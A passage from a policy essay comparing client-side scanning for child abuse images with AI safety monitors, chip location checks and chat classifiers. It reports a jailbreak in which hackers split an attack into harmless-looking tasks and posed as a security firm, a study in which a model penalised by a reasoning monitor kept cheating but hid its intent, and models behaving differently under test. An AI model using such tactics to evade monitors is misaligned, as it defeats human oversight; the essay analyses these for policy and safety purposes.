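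The main intended customers are businesses whose contracts forbid the AI company from storing their data. Such a business could verify that safety monitoring stays within the agreed limits, while the AI company would still get the results it needs. For these two parties, the attestation helps answer the software question, and the signed plan answers the list question. The plan is also easier to check than a hash list because people can read it.

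It only partly answers the use question, because the AI company could still pass the results to somebody else. The customer also has to trust the hardware. Thomas and colleagues decided against relying on trusted execution environments, citing attacks on an Intel version. Jain and colleagues' result is also relevant, because an open-source language model is also a neural network and could have a hidden function. A dishonest customer might learn what to avoid saying from a plan detailed enough to detect weapons work.

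The proposal suits a bank or a hospital better than the public. A person with a free chatbot account can't negotiate a plan and would probably click "agree" to whatever the company offered. A consumer organisation might sign on behalf of many users, but it would need the expertise to judge the plan.

Another proposal addresses how entire data centres are used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes hashing all the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI computers. The operator records the inputs, the outputs and their hashes. Inspectors can later have the computation for a particular hash rerun and check whether the result matches the record.

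The operator has to decide how much traffic each hash should cover. One hash for a whole month takes almost no storage, but checking it means repeating a month of computation. Hashing each network packet separately makes checks quick, but on a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second in 1,500-byte packets, 32-byte hashes would take up about 23 terabytes a day. The method could reveal that a company had run an undeclared search through its customers' chats on those machines, but not what employees did with a list of flagged users after downloading it.

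Government institutes already test some AI safeguards, which mainly helps answer the software question. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testers got much more access than an ordinary attacker would, including to unreleased versions of safeguards. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and one discovery led Anthropic to redesign part of its system.

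These testers are the closest thing AI has to the adversarial auditors that Abelson and colleagues wanted. But the companies invited them, chose much of what the public learned about the results, and can replace a classifier soon after a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026).

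Published error rates also help answer the software question, but only if somebody can check them. The claim that PhotoDNA makes one mistake in 50 billion circulated for years without any published test to support it. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is much easier to test. A researcher who sent 20,000 harmless messages would expect about ten refusals, and a hundred would suggest that the company's figure was wrong or that the messages were unlike its normal traffic. This test works because the sender sees each refusal. If a monitor silently refers conversations to an employee, outsiders have to rely on the company to report how often that happens.

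Scheffler and colleagues' third check could help here, and it would need little cryptography on a company's own server. A chat service could tell users, after some delay, that an employee had read one of their conversations and found nothing wrong. If many people received such notices about chats unrelated to weapons or violence, journalists could discover that the monitor's purpose had widened. But a person who had fooled the reviewer would get the same notice and learn which conversation had aroused suspicion.

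## The case for scanning, and what is lost without it

A company could avoid audits, custodians and false matches by not scanning. Supporters of scanning argue that this would harm children, including many whose abuse ended years ago but whose pictures still circulate.

### What scanning finds

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, an average of about 190 times a day. Hash matching suits this harm well because the images are already known. User complaints are a poor fit because people who trade the images won't report each other and the victim never sees the exchange.

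Supporters also hope to find children who are still in danger. NCMEC's software recognises familiar files, so its analysts can concentrate on new ones. Of the 29.4 million images companies submitted in 2025, 13.9 million were unique. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. That is only about one report in 400, but each could concern a child the police can still reach.

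NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 21.2 million from companies and 170,193 from the public. These figures somewhat exaggerate the value of scanning, because companies also file reports when users complain. Much of the reporting depends on a few companies, since five of them sent more than 75% of the reports.

Report counts are a poor measure of abuse. NCMEC cautions in *Data Insights* that its figures show only how much is reported, not how common a crime is. For example, reports of adults enticing children online rose by 158% in 2025, but a 2024 American law had introduced a requirement for companies to report such cases.

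### Levy and Robinson's argument

Levy and Robinson, the two GCHQ technical directors, complained in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* that the debate had shrunk to one technique and one crime. They divided online child sexual abuse into seven types:

- teenagers willingly exchanging nude pictures
- people passing on abuse images in disgust or as a misguided joke
- offenders trading images
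- offenders grooming children
- offenders talking in pairs
- offenders talking in groups
- offenders paying to watch live abuse

Levy and Robinson argued that whether a scanner's weakness matters depends on which of these harms it is meant to stop. An offender who trades images may install a modified app that reports nothing, but a child who is being groomed has no reason to do that. A groomer who sends a child real abuse images also gains nothing by altering harmless pictures to set off the scanner. For attempts to frame someone, they relied on the several checks that come before a police referral.

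They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, if engineers designed the safeguards for each service and type of harm. They also wanted a common framework for weighing benefits against harms, but did not supply one.

Levy and Robinson's insistence on detail is persuasive, but it does little to support Apple's plan. Apple wanted to find offenders' collections, and the two concede that evasion is a real problem when the person with the phone is the offender. Their argument works best for software that protects the phone's owner.

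In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and sent 20,038 of them to local police. That year the police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over offences related to child abuse, and the authorities "safeguarded" more than 8,700 children. But Levy and Robinson acknowledged that they had no data connecting individual reports to convictions. A report might open a new case, add evidence to an old one, or merely show that a known suspect had committed more offences.

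### Anderson's reply

Anderson tried to fill that gap by estimating that the agency's work led to about 750 prosecutions for indecent images, less than 3% of the 27,233 such prosecutions in 2019. He doesn't show the calculation, but he notes that about 12% of child sexual abuse investigations lead to a charge, and 12% of 6,500 suspects is 780.

The estimate is fragile. Image cases may well lead to a charge more often than other abuse cases, because the evidence is on the suspect's own device. If half of the 6,500 had been prosecuted, the share would have been 12% instead of 3%.

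Anderson's broader objection is that scanning looks for abuse in the wrong place. In a Canadian survey of 150 people whose abusers had recorded them and put the images online, half of those with a single abuser named a family member. For those with several abusers, the main one was usually a relative too. He would rather fund social workers, sex education and local police officers who know which families are in trouble. He also cites Operation Ore, a British investigation whose suspects included men whose stolen credit cards had been used to buy abuse images, and in which at least one innocent man killed himself.

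The Canadian survey also supports the case for scanning. For 87% of the victims, the abuse began before they were 12. A young child who lives with the abuser is unlikely to report him, and a picture he shares may be the first sign that anyone outside the home sees. Anderson accepts that scanning occasionally catches such abusers. Neither he nor Levy and Robinson could say whether this happens ten times a year or a thousand. Knowing that number would do more to settle the argument than another count of reports.

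### When the law lapsed

European law has twice left companies without permission to scan private messages. The first gap began in December 2020, when new rules extended the confidentiality of communications to messaging apps, and Facebook switched off its detection tools for private messages in the EU. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary law took effect in 2021.

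The second gap began on 3 April 2026, after Parliament refused to extend that law, and lasted until July. Germany's BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found in June that this had not happened. The BKA was still getting more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. The numbers had fallen slightly, but they often fluctuate, and the BKA could not yet link the decrease to the law's expiry.

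The two results differ mainly because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced in 2026 that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, such as their terms of service and the EU's Digital Services Act. Meister concludes that the temporary law is unnecessary, but that follows only if large companies remain willing to scan without it, and a company with more cautious lawyers might stop. The 2026 lapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if scanning ended.

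The earlier gap is better evidence on that question. It suggests that when a big company stops scanning, most of the reports disappear and other sources don't replace them. Reports fell by 58%, but arrests and rescues of children did not necessarily fall as much, because many of the missing reports may have concerned the same viral videos or material that the police could not use.

### What Apple's decision is said to have cost

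Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports in 2023, while Google sent more than a million. Child-safety groups cite such figures as evidence of abuse that Apple does not detect. They are right that Apple finds very little, but the gap between the companies can't show how many offenders use iCloud, because Google was searching for abuse material and Apple wasn't.

When Apple dropped the photo scanner in December 2022, it also began to offer optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In its 2023 letter, Apple warned of mission creep and argued that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for thieves. The security argument is stronger for photos that Apple can't read than for the rest. If customers have not turned on the extra encryption, Apple holds the keys and could scan their photos on its own servers, as its competitors do, without putting a scanner on their phones.

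Two survivors using the names Amy and Jessica sued in 2024 over Apple's failure to do either. Diana Novak Jones reported for Reuters that they sought to represent 2,680 people and put the damages at up to $32.8 billion, or about $12 million each. This figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of their injuries and doesn't measure how much harm a scanner would have prevented.

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026, and the plaintiffs cannot refile it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post or store. A tool that detects abuse images has to review users' content, so the judge treated Apple's choice not to install one as a publisher's decision, which the law protects. That protection applied whether or not Apple knew that people were misusing iCloud. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

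The judge was plainly unhappy with this outcome. She acknowledged that a duty to scan would somewhat reduce the privacy of millions of people, but wrote of the victims that "they deserve better" and called on lawmakers to act. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, objected that she had mentioned encryption only twice and said too little about what it protects. He argued that forcing Apple to search private files would give hostile governments and other attackers a new way to break in.

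A duty to scan could also hinder prosecutions in the United States. If the government compels a company to search, the company may count as a government agent, as NCMEC did in *Ackerman*, and a court could then exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. Prosecutors have been able to use such evidence partly because companies scan by choice.

West Virginia's attorney general has brought a similar case, arguing that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield CSAM from detection (Dickerson, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*, 2026). A federal court sent the case back to state court in July 2026. In May 2025, a federal judge dismissed an earlier case brought on behalf of a nine-year-old but allowed her to amend her consumer-protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Child Abuse Victim's Putative Class Suit Over ICloud File-Sharing*, 2025).

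### Reports, metadata and warnings

American law already treats user reporting, an alternative to scanning, differently. In a case against Twitter, the appeals court that would also hear Amy and Jessica's appeal let victims sue over a faulty system for reporting CSAM. Section 230 did not protect Twitter from that claim, because a company can fix its reporting system without monitoring anyone's messages.

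User reports are useful when somebody in the conversation wants help. Anderson cites a survey in which half the victims of serious sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) tried to tell the platform, and 89% told friends or family. He blames companies for making moderators hard to reach to save money. The law also discourages reports, because a British 16-year-old who complains about an intimate video of herself may be confessing to making an illegal image. People do use services that don't require such a confession. NCMEC's Take It Down received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos.

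Metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, can reveal suspicious behaviour without anyone reading a message. Levy and Robinson give the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children, most of whom reject it. A company can close the account whether it belongs to a groomer or a spammer, but the police need stronger evidence. Few judges would authorise a search because software had given somebody a high score, a prospect Levy and Robinson compare to the film *Minority Report*.

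| Method | Works best against | Main weakness | Who learns of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Grooming, blackmail and bullying | Somebody has to recognise the harm and dare to report it | Whomever the user tells |
| Metadata | Accounts that approach many children | Innocent accounts can look similar, and the police get little evidence | The company |
| Warnings on the device | Children receiving or sending nude images | The child can ignore them | Only the user |
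| Content scanning | Offenders trading known images | It searches everyone's content | The company, and perhaps the police |

The first three methods do little about two offenders who trade known images in private. Neither wants a warning or will complain, and their metadata may look like that of any two friends. Supporters of scanning are right that the alternatives don't replace it for this crime. The alternatives work better against grooming and blackmail, where one party is a victim who might accept help.

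### Whom the software serves

Most critics of Apple's photo scanner did not object to the nudity warning Apple eventually released, although it also examined private pictures on the phone.

The usual explanation, that the warning reports to nobody, is true but incomplete. Antivirus programs also search people's files for a list of targets someone else chose, and many send their findings to the manufacturer. Customers accept this because the program looks for things that would hurt them, whereas the photo scanner would have looked for evidence against them.

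This difference changes most of the problems that the scanning dispute uncovered. The owner of a protective tool has little reason to evade it. A false alarm causes a moment's annoyance. A government that made the nudity warning detect other material would learn nothing, because no results leave the phone.

Apple's first version of the warning would also have notified parents. More than 90 civil-society groups objected to it, as well as to the scanner, because they feared for children with abusive or intolerant parents, especially gay and transgender children. That version would have served parents, sometimes against the child's interests. Opposition to the warning mostly faded once Apple removed the notifications.

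The language models that Levy and Robinson wanted to run on phones would also have helped the owner, by warning a child when a conversation seemed to be heading towards grooming and suggesting that the child report it to a moderator. Anderson, who opposed nearly everything else in their paper, thought an alarm under the user's control "might well be lawful" but doubted that it would work. In the research Levy and Robinson cited, the software took an average of between 26 and 161 messages to raise an alarm, and its developers had trained it on conversations between adults instead of real grooming.

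It is also hard to know how much good such warnings do, because the software reports to nobody and so no one can count the children who heed them. The warnings could prevent a great deal of harm without producing any statistics. Photo scanning does produce impressive statistics, but it would do so whether or not it protected anyone.

### What AI monitors have caught

AI companies make a case for monitoring that resembles NCMEC's, but with far smaller numbers. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In October, OpenAI announced that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including propaganda campaigns, scams and hacking groups.

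Anthropic's November 2025 report is the most informative. A group that the company believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. The hackers split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude would probably have refused an honest request for the whole operation. Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts over about ten days and notified the victims.

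Without monitoring, the company and the people the hackers attacked might never have learned that the model's refusals had failed. A developer that sees how attackers got around a safeguard can also use what it learns to improve the next one, a benefit with no close equivalent in Apple's plan.

The reports share the weaknesses of NCMEC's figures. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't count the ones they missed. Closing an account doesn't prove that an attack stopped, because the attacker may switch to another company's model or run one on a private computer. In the extortion case, the monitoring worked only after the criminal had harmed 17 organisations.

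Some of the largest batches of reports are nearly useless to the police. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found possible CSAM in AI training data. Those reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. Amazon's search may still have done good by keeping the images out of a model, and it did not require anyone to read customers' chats. About 182,000 of the other reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM.

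### Could other limits replace reading chats?

Refusal is the least intrusive safeguard. The model or its safety classifier can withhold an answer without anyone storing the conversation or alerting an employee. But refusal alone lets attackers keep trying. If a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

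Limits on accounts help with this, and they require only a count of refusals. If the company closes an account after ten refusals, the attacker's chance of success falls to just under 10%. With 20 accounts, it is back to 87%, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get. The virologist from the earlier example, 2% of whose legitimate questions set off the classifier, would also lose their account after about 500 messages.

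Restricted access could solve the virologist's problem. Companies already let some security professionals apply for capabilities they withhold from the public, and they could do the same for biologists. Applicants would give up anonymity rather than the privacy of every conversation, and many laboratories would probably accept that. Students and independent researchers would find it harder to qualify, and a verified scientist could still have bad intentions or have their password stolen.

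These measures could replace much of the monitoring for dangers recognisable in a single answer, such as a weapon recipe. They are weaker against the November 2025 attack, in which no single request had to look dangerous. Metadata might have raised suspicion, since the hackers' agents sent thousands of requests, often several per second. But a legitimate company testing its own network could produce the same traffic, so a person or a program has to read the content to tell the two apart.

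That reader could be software, and it could start with a few accounts instead of everyone's chats. A company could use request patterns to choose the accounts, have the software summarise their activity, and let an employee open a conversation only if the summary gave a specific reason. This would miss a patient attacker who kept the traffic low. It resembles the European Parliament's preference for searching specific suspects, and it shares the drawback that nobody looks at a person's messages until that person is a suspect.

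## Where the comparison with AI safety monitors holds and where it fails

Abelson and colleagues found no design for a client-side scanner that would give the police substantial help without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people. Their reasons depend on facts about phone scanning, and most AI safety monitors differ from a phone scanner in at least one of them. The most important are whom the monitor watches, where it runs, whether its operator could already read the content, whether it searches for known items or judges whether content belongs to a category, and how much harm it guards against.

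### Five points of comparison

A false alarm about a person can lead to a closed account and a police search, as it did for the father in San Francisco, while one about an AI model takes up some computing time and an employee's attention. A company may also read everything a model writes and try thousands of times to make it misbehave, which it could never do to a customer. The objections to false alarms and mission creep are therefore weaker when a monitor watches only a machine, but monitors seldom watch only machines.

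A monitor on the operator's server is harder to attack and to audit than one on the customer's device, because outsiders have no copy to study. Most of the evidence that attackers can defeat perceptual hashes therefore applies less to a server-side monitor.

A scanner that reports the contents of encrypted messages breaks a promise of privacy that an AI company holding readable text never made. The company's monitor still affects users' privacy, because it reads conversations that the company could previously have read but didn't. Hotel staff have a key to every room, but guests would object if they searched the rooms each morning and kept notes. The remaining privacy objection is about how much the company reads, how long it keeps the text and who else sees it.

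Safeguards that work entry by entry, such as comparing two custodians' lists or proving that a particular photo isn't on a list, don't work on a classifier that detects a category of content. A written description of the category is easier to check than a list of hashes, but what the classifier flags may not match it.

The size of the harm affects how many false alarms and how much intrusion people should accept, but not how often the monitor makes mistakes, how easily an attacker can fool it, or what a future government could do with it. The lessons of the scanning dispute therefore still hold when the danger is graver, though the danger can outweigh them.

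| | Scanner in an encrypted messaging app | Classifier on a chat service | Monitor of a company's AI agents | Location check on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it watches | The phone's owner | The user and the chatbot | Mainly a model | The chip's owner |
| Where it runs | The owner's phone | The provider's servers | Servers the company controls or rents | The customer's hardware |
| Could the operator already read the content? | No | Yes | Usually | No, and the check doesn't read it |
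| What it looks for | Usually known images | A category | A category | A place |
| Harm it guards against | Sexual abuse of children | Anything from scams to mass-casualty weapons | Anything from a deleted file to a model that escapes human control | Smuggled computing power |

### A classifier on a chat service

Messages on a chat service are readable on its servers whether or not a safety classifier is running, so the classifier doesn't expose otherwise private messages the way scanning encrypted ones does.

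The scan does add a judgement about the person who wrote the message. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller is fatal, because a relative has just swallowed a handful, loses little privacy if the classifier scans the question and keeps no record, but much more if the question stays on file for two years with a high danger score. For this kind of monitor, the rules about storage and human access matter more for privacy than the scan itself.

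Mission creep is easier with AI monitors than with scanning on a phone, because the provider can change the targets without sending users a software update. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* observes that AI companies already monitor chats to catch harmful use and to learn how people use their products. Neither purpose is sinister, but a company that can sort a billion chats by topic for its product team could also sort them by political opinion, and its customers would have no technical way to notice. OpenAI's changing rules on police referrals show that the consequences of being flagged can grow even if the targets stay the same.

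The problems of custody and of false alarms when real targets are rare are almost the same for AI safety monitors as for client-side scanning. Custody is a problem because somebody has to hold the knowledge that the classifier looks for, as the American nuclear agency does for Anthropic's nuclear-weapons classifier.

The privacy difference may not last. In 2024 Apple announced servers that run AI models on customers' data and are designed so that Apple can't read it, and Meta announced something similar for WhatsApp in 2025. If chatbots moved to such servers, a safety classifier would have to run inside the part the provider can't read, and its alarms would be the main way information about a conversation could get out. The provider could no longer argue that it already had the text. Nearly every objection to scanning encrypted messages would apply, including that a government could order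 the provider to look for something else.

### A monitor of AI agents inside a company

Suppose an insurance company uses AI agents to answer letters and update claims, and a second model reads the record of everything they do. This monitor is meant to detect an agent that deletes files, copies passwords or tries to switch the monitor off.

The insurer can test this monitor much more thoroughly than outsiders could test a CSAM scanner. For example, it can stage 3,000 harmful actions in a copy of its own systems. If the monitor catches all of them, the insurer can be 95% confident, by the rule of thumb from Apple's accuracy test, that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000. That estimate holds only for the kinds of action the insurer thought to stage, and only if the agent would behave the same way at work as in a test. A capable model may be able to tell a test from real work and behave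 differently in each.

A model can also learn to evade its monitor without anybody intending it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described penalising a model whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat on coding tasks in the model's written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer wrote down its intention. Offenders who trade images can experiment on a scanner, but nobody trains them automatically on each alarm. A company that wants to rely on its monitor should therefore be very cautious about using the alarms to train the agents being monitored.

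The record is full of other people's information, even if few people think an AI model has much claim to privacy. When a customer writes to the insurer about a cancer diagnosis, both the agent and the monitor read the letter. If the agents handle 10,000 letters a day and the insurer keeps the monitor's records for 90 days, those records will contain 900,000 letters, a second copy that a thief could steal. A monitor that looks for copied passwords may also collect a file of them. The material to guard is the company's ordinary secrets rather than a list of weapons recipes, and ordinary precautions help, such as removing names and passwords before storing anything.

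The record also shows what each employee asked the agents to do, and when. A manager could use it to find out who works slowly, or who wanted help with a letter to a union. This would be a clear case of mission creep, because the records already exist and the new use requires no new technology. German law gives works councils, which employees elect, a say in whether a company may introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A council could protect employees by insisting that nobody use the agents' records in performance reviews. The insurer's customers have no such council to represent them, and many won't know that an agent opened their letters.

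The company can easily audit the monitor because it controls the agents, the monitor and the records, and can replay any alarm it doubts. It can also invite outsiders, as OpenAI did with METR, which found gaps in its monitoring. The employees and customers whose information passes through the system can't replay alarms or bring in outside auditors.

### Filters on the customer's own device

For filters on people's own devices, as for Apple's nudity warning, much depends on whom the software serves. The security engineer Alec Muffett, in *Important Note*, sorts features by colour on that basis:

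- Green features serve the user directly, like a spell-checker.
- Amber features serve the platform, for example by preventing fraud, and users who dislike them can go elsewhere.
- Red features compromise the privacy of encrypted messages, or serve the state, the police or an abstract cause such as preventing terrorism.

An amber feature turns red if the law makes it compulsory. He judges an on-device filter by whether it leaks even one bit of information to anybody else. He did not object to Google's plan for an AI model that would monitor phone calls on the device, as long as it sent no logs or other signals anywhere.

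Muffett accepts that governments could later demand such signals, and says people should resist when that happens. Abelson and colleagues are less willing to wait, because a software update could extend a scanner from still images to voice, text or video. Apple's nudity warning has spread to more features since 2021 and still doesn't report to anyone, which supports Muffett so far. But he was defending features that users can turn off. The British idea of blocking nude images by default, unless adults prove their age, would fail his test even if the phone never reported anyone, because the filter would no longer serve only the phone's owner.

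The owner can also remove a filter that works against them. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter that blacked out sexual pictures. Anyone running the program at home could switch the filter off by editing a few lines of code. The filter compared each picture with a short list of forbidden concepts, which its developers had published only as strings of numbers. Researchers in Zurich worked out what the numbers stood for and found that the filter checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore.

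Secrecy failed there for the same reason it failed for NeuralHash, but the discovery also did some good, because users learned what the filter covered. If the filter had also reported people, those who wanted to make abuse images would have removed it, and it would have kept searching everyone else.

### Location checks on AI chips

American lawmakers want to build a check into AI chips, partly because hardware is harder to edit than software. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China, and smugglers try to evade the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require manufacturers to build location verification into such chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Exporters would have to notify the Commerce Department if they had credible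 information that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that somebody had tampered with the mechanism.

The bill also allows milder methods. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists facility inspections, company attestations, and a signal that the chip would send when it comes online. Of these, only the signal resembles client-side scanning.

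Such a signal can be used to measure delay. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100*t* km away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away, or 1,500 km if the signal somehow travelled at the full speed of light. Both distances fall short of the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

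This check works better than a perceptual hash in two respects. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive early unless somebody has extracted the key. Slow networks will cause false alarms, but the server can repeat the request, and one quick reply shows that the chip is close enough. With a perceptual hash, scanning the same innocent photo again only produces the same false match.

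An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that a delay-based check protects privacy because it can confirm a chip's location without sending any additional data. That is true of a single check, but the combined results would show where the world's advanced chips are, including those in sensitive American systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might be able to read these results. Nobody has to keep a list of forbidden material, but somebody still has to protect the location records and the keys.

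A chip's location may also not be enough to determine whether anyone has broken the rules. The Center gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could belong to a Google or Microsoft cloud service, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. To tell them apart, an official would need to know who is using the chip and for what, which a location check can't reveal. These limits would create pressure to collect more information. The 2025 version of the bill already called for officials to study whether chips should have mechanisms that verify their workload or impair their performance. The June 2026 version no longer lists the study of disabling chips.

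The bill has advanced but has not become law. Supporters say it would make American chips harder to smuggle and deny computing power to adversaries (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July it was set to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other export-control measures. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made passage more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). An advocate of AI regulation quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said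 that week that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was up to 65%.

### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, set out its objection in August 2025. At the time, some American policymakers wanted chips with built-in controls, and China's cyber regulator suspected that Nvidia's chips already had them. The regulator had summoned the company over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report reproduced in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) says that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the company's reply.

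In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber denied that the company's chips had such features and argued that they never should. Nvidia's processors run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, and he wrote that a control that could disable them would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a remote control for your car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after you buy the car. Supporters of built-in controls had cited the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replied that those are optional and the user controls them.

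His distinction is much the same as Muffett's, and it is a good argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a location check that can only report where a chip is. An attacker who took over the check would learn where the chips are, but couldn't stop an MRI machine unless the check were connected to the chip's other functions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that the check could give attackers a way into the chip, but whether it would depends on the design, which the engineers have yet to produce.

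Reber and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that gave the authorities a built-in way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who later co-wrote *Bugs in our pockets*, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center misdescribes this flaw as giving unauthorised people access through the back door. Clipper is therefore good evidence that owners can defeat a control built into their own hardware, but weaker evidence that strangers will take it over.

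In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data centre operators can choose to install. It sends information about their chips' power use, workload and errors to an online dashboard. According to Newsroom America, it could also indicate which country a chip is in. The software can't change how the chips run, and Nvidia promised to publish the code of the part that customers install. The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available.

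Nvidia offers location monitoring to customers who want it, which is the kind of optional tool Reber had recommended. The Washington Examiner piece already uses this tool to argue for compulsion, saying that a requirement to use it is missing. Hollywood's studios had argued similarly about BT's Cleanfeed filter.

The industry also argues that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

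Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. He is preparing this before Congress has required chips to show where they are. He has announced the plan openly, so it isn't mission creep in the sense used here, but it does suggest that a location requirement would be followed by others.

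### Does a catastrophe change the answer?

The best argument for setting the scanning dispute aside is that AI monitoring guards against much larger harms. An abuse image does terrible and lasting damage to the child it shows, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and there would be no chance to improve the monitor after its first serious failure. Suppose an attack would kill ten million people, and monitoring chats reduces the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 100,000. That saves 100 lives a year on average, which might well justify some wrong refusals and lost privacy. On this view, people who reject Apple's scanner can consistently accept a weapons classifier that makes more mistakes.

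The strongest reply is that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If reading private email lowered the risk by another 1 in 100,000, it would save another 100 lives, and the same could be said of searching everyone's phone or recording every purchase of laboratory equipment. When ten million deaths are at stake, almost any intrusion looks justified. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of something that has never happened, so the monitor's supporters have to guess the number that decides the answer. They can then say that the monitor is working if no attack occurs, and that it should have been stronger if one does.

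A serious purpose also makes secrecy easier to justify. The more dangerous the knowledge in a monitor, the fewer people are allowed to inspect it, so the monitors with the strongest justification are the hardest to check. Officials have a further reason to expand such a monitor's scope, since they would be blamed for missing an attack but rarely for searching too many innocent people.

Something similar happened in the United States after the attacks of September 2001, when the serious purpose of finding terrorists protected a surveillance programme for more than a decade, although it achieved very little. The National Security Agency secretly collected the records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public got proof of it only in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had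 found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

This precedent shows that the seriousness of a danger is no evidence that a particular monitor reduces it, though it doesn't show that a weapons classifier is a bad idea. How much a chat monitor reduces the danger depends on whether a capable attacker would switch to a model without one. If people can download equally good unmonitored models, the monitor helps mainly by stopping those who are careless or in a hurry. It helps much more while the most capable models run only on their developers' servers.

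The argument from catastrophe also justifies only some kinds of monitoring. It can justify a classifier that withholds instructions for making a nerve agent, and perhaps human review of the most alarming requests, but it doesn't justify keeping the same chats for a product team, a copyright lawsuit or a drug investigation. Anyone who defends a monitor by citing the risk of a pandemic should be willing to have the law limit it to dangers of that kind, and anyone who defends a broader monitor needs a separate argument for its other uses.

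### The four lessons in the three cases

| Lesson | Classifier on a chat service | Monitor of AI agents in a company | Monitor on hardware or software the customer owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms and evasion | Holds in part: harmless messages set it off, but the provider can limit attempts and retrain it quickly | Holds in part: an alarm usually stops a task instead of accusing a person, but the agent may learn to evade the monitor | Holds in part: owners can study or remove a filter, but a delay-based location check is harder to fool |
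| Mission creep | Holds: the provider already has the text and can change the targets without telling anyone | Holds: records kept to watch the agents can also be used to watch employees | Holds: an optional tool can become compulsory, and a location check can lead to licences |
| Trust in custodians | Holds: somebody has to hold the dangerous knowledge, and few people may check it | Fails: most such monitors need no secret list, though the company must guard its records | Holds in part: a filter may have hidden targets, while a location check has only keys and a map to protect |
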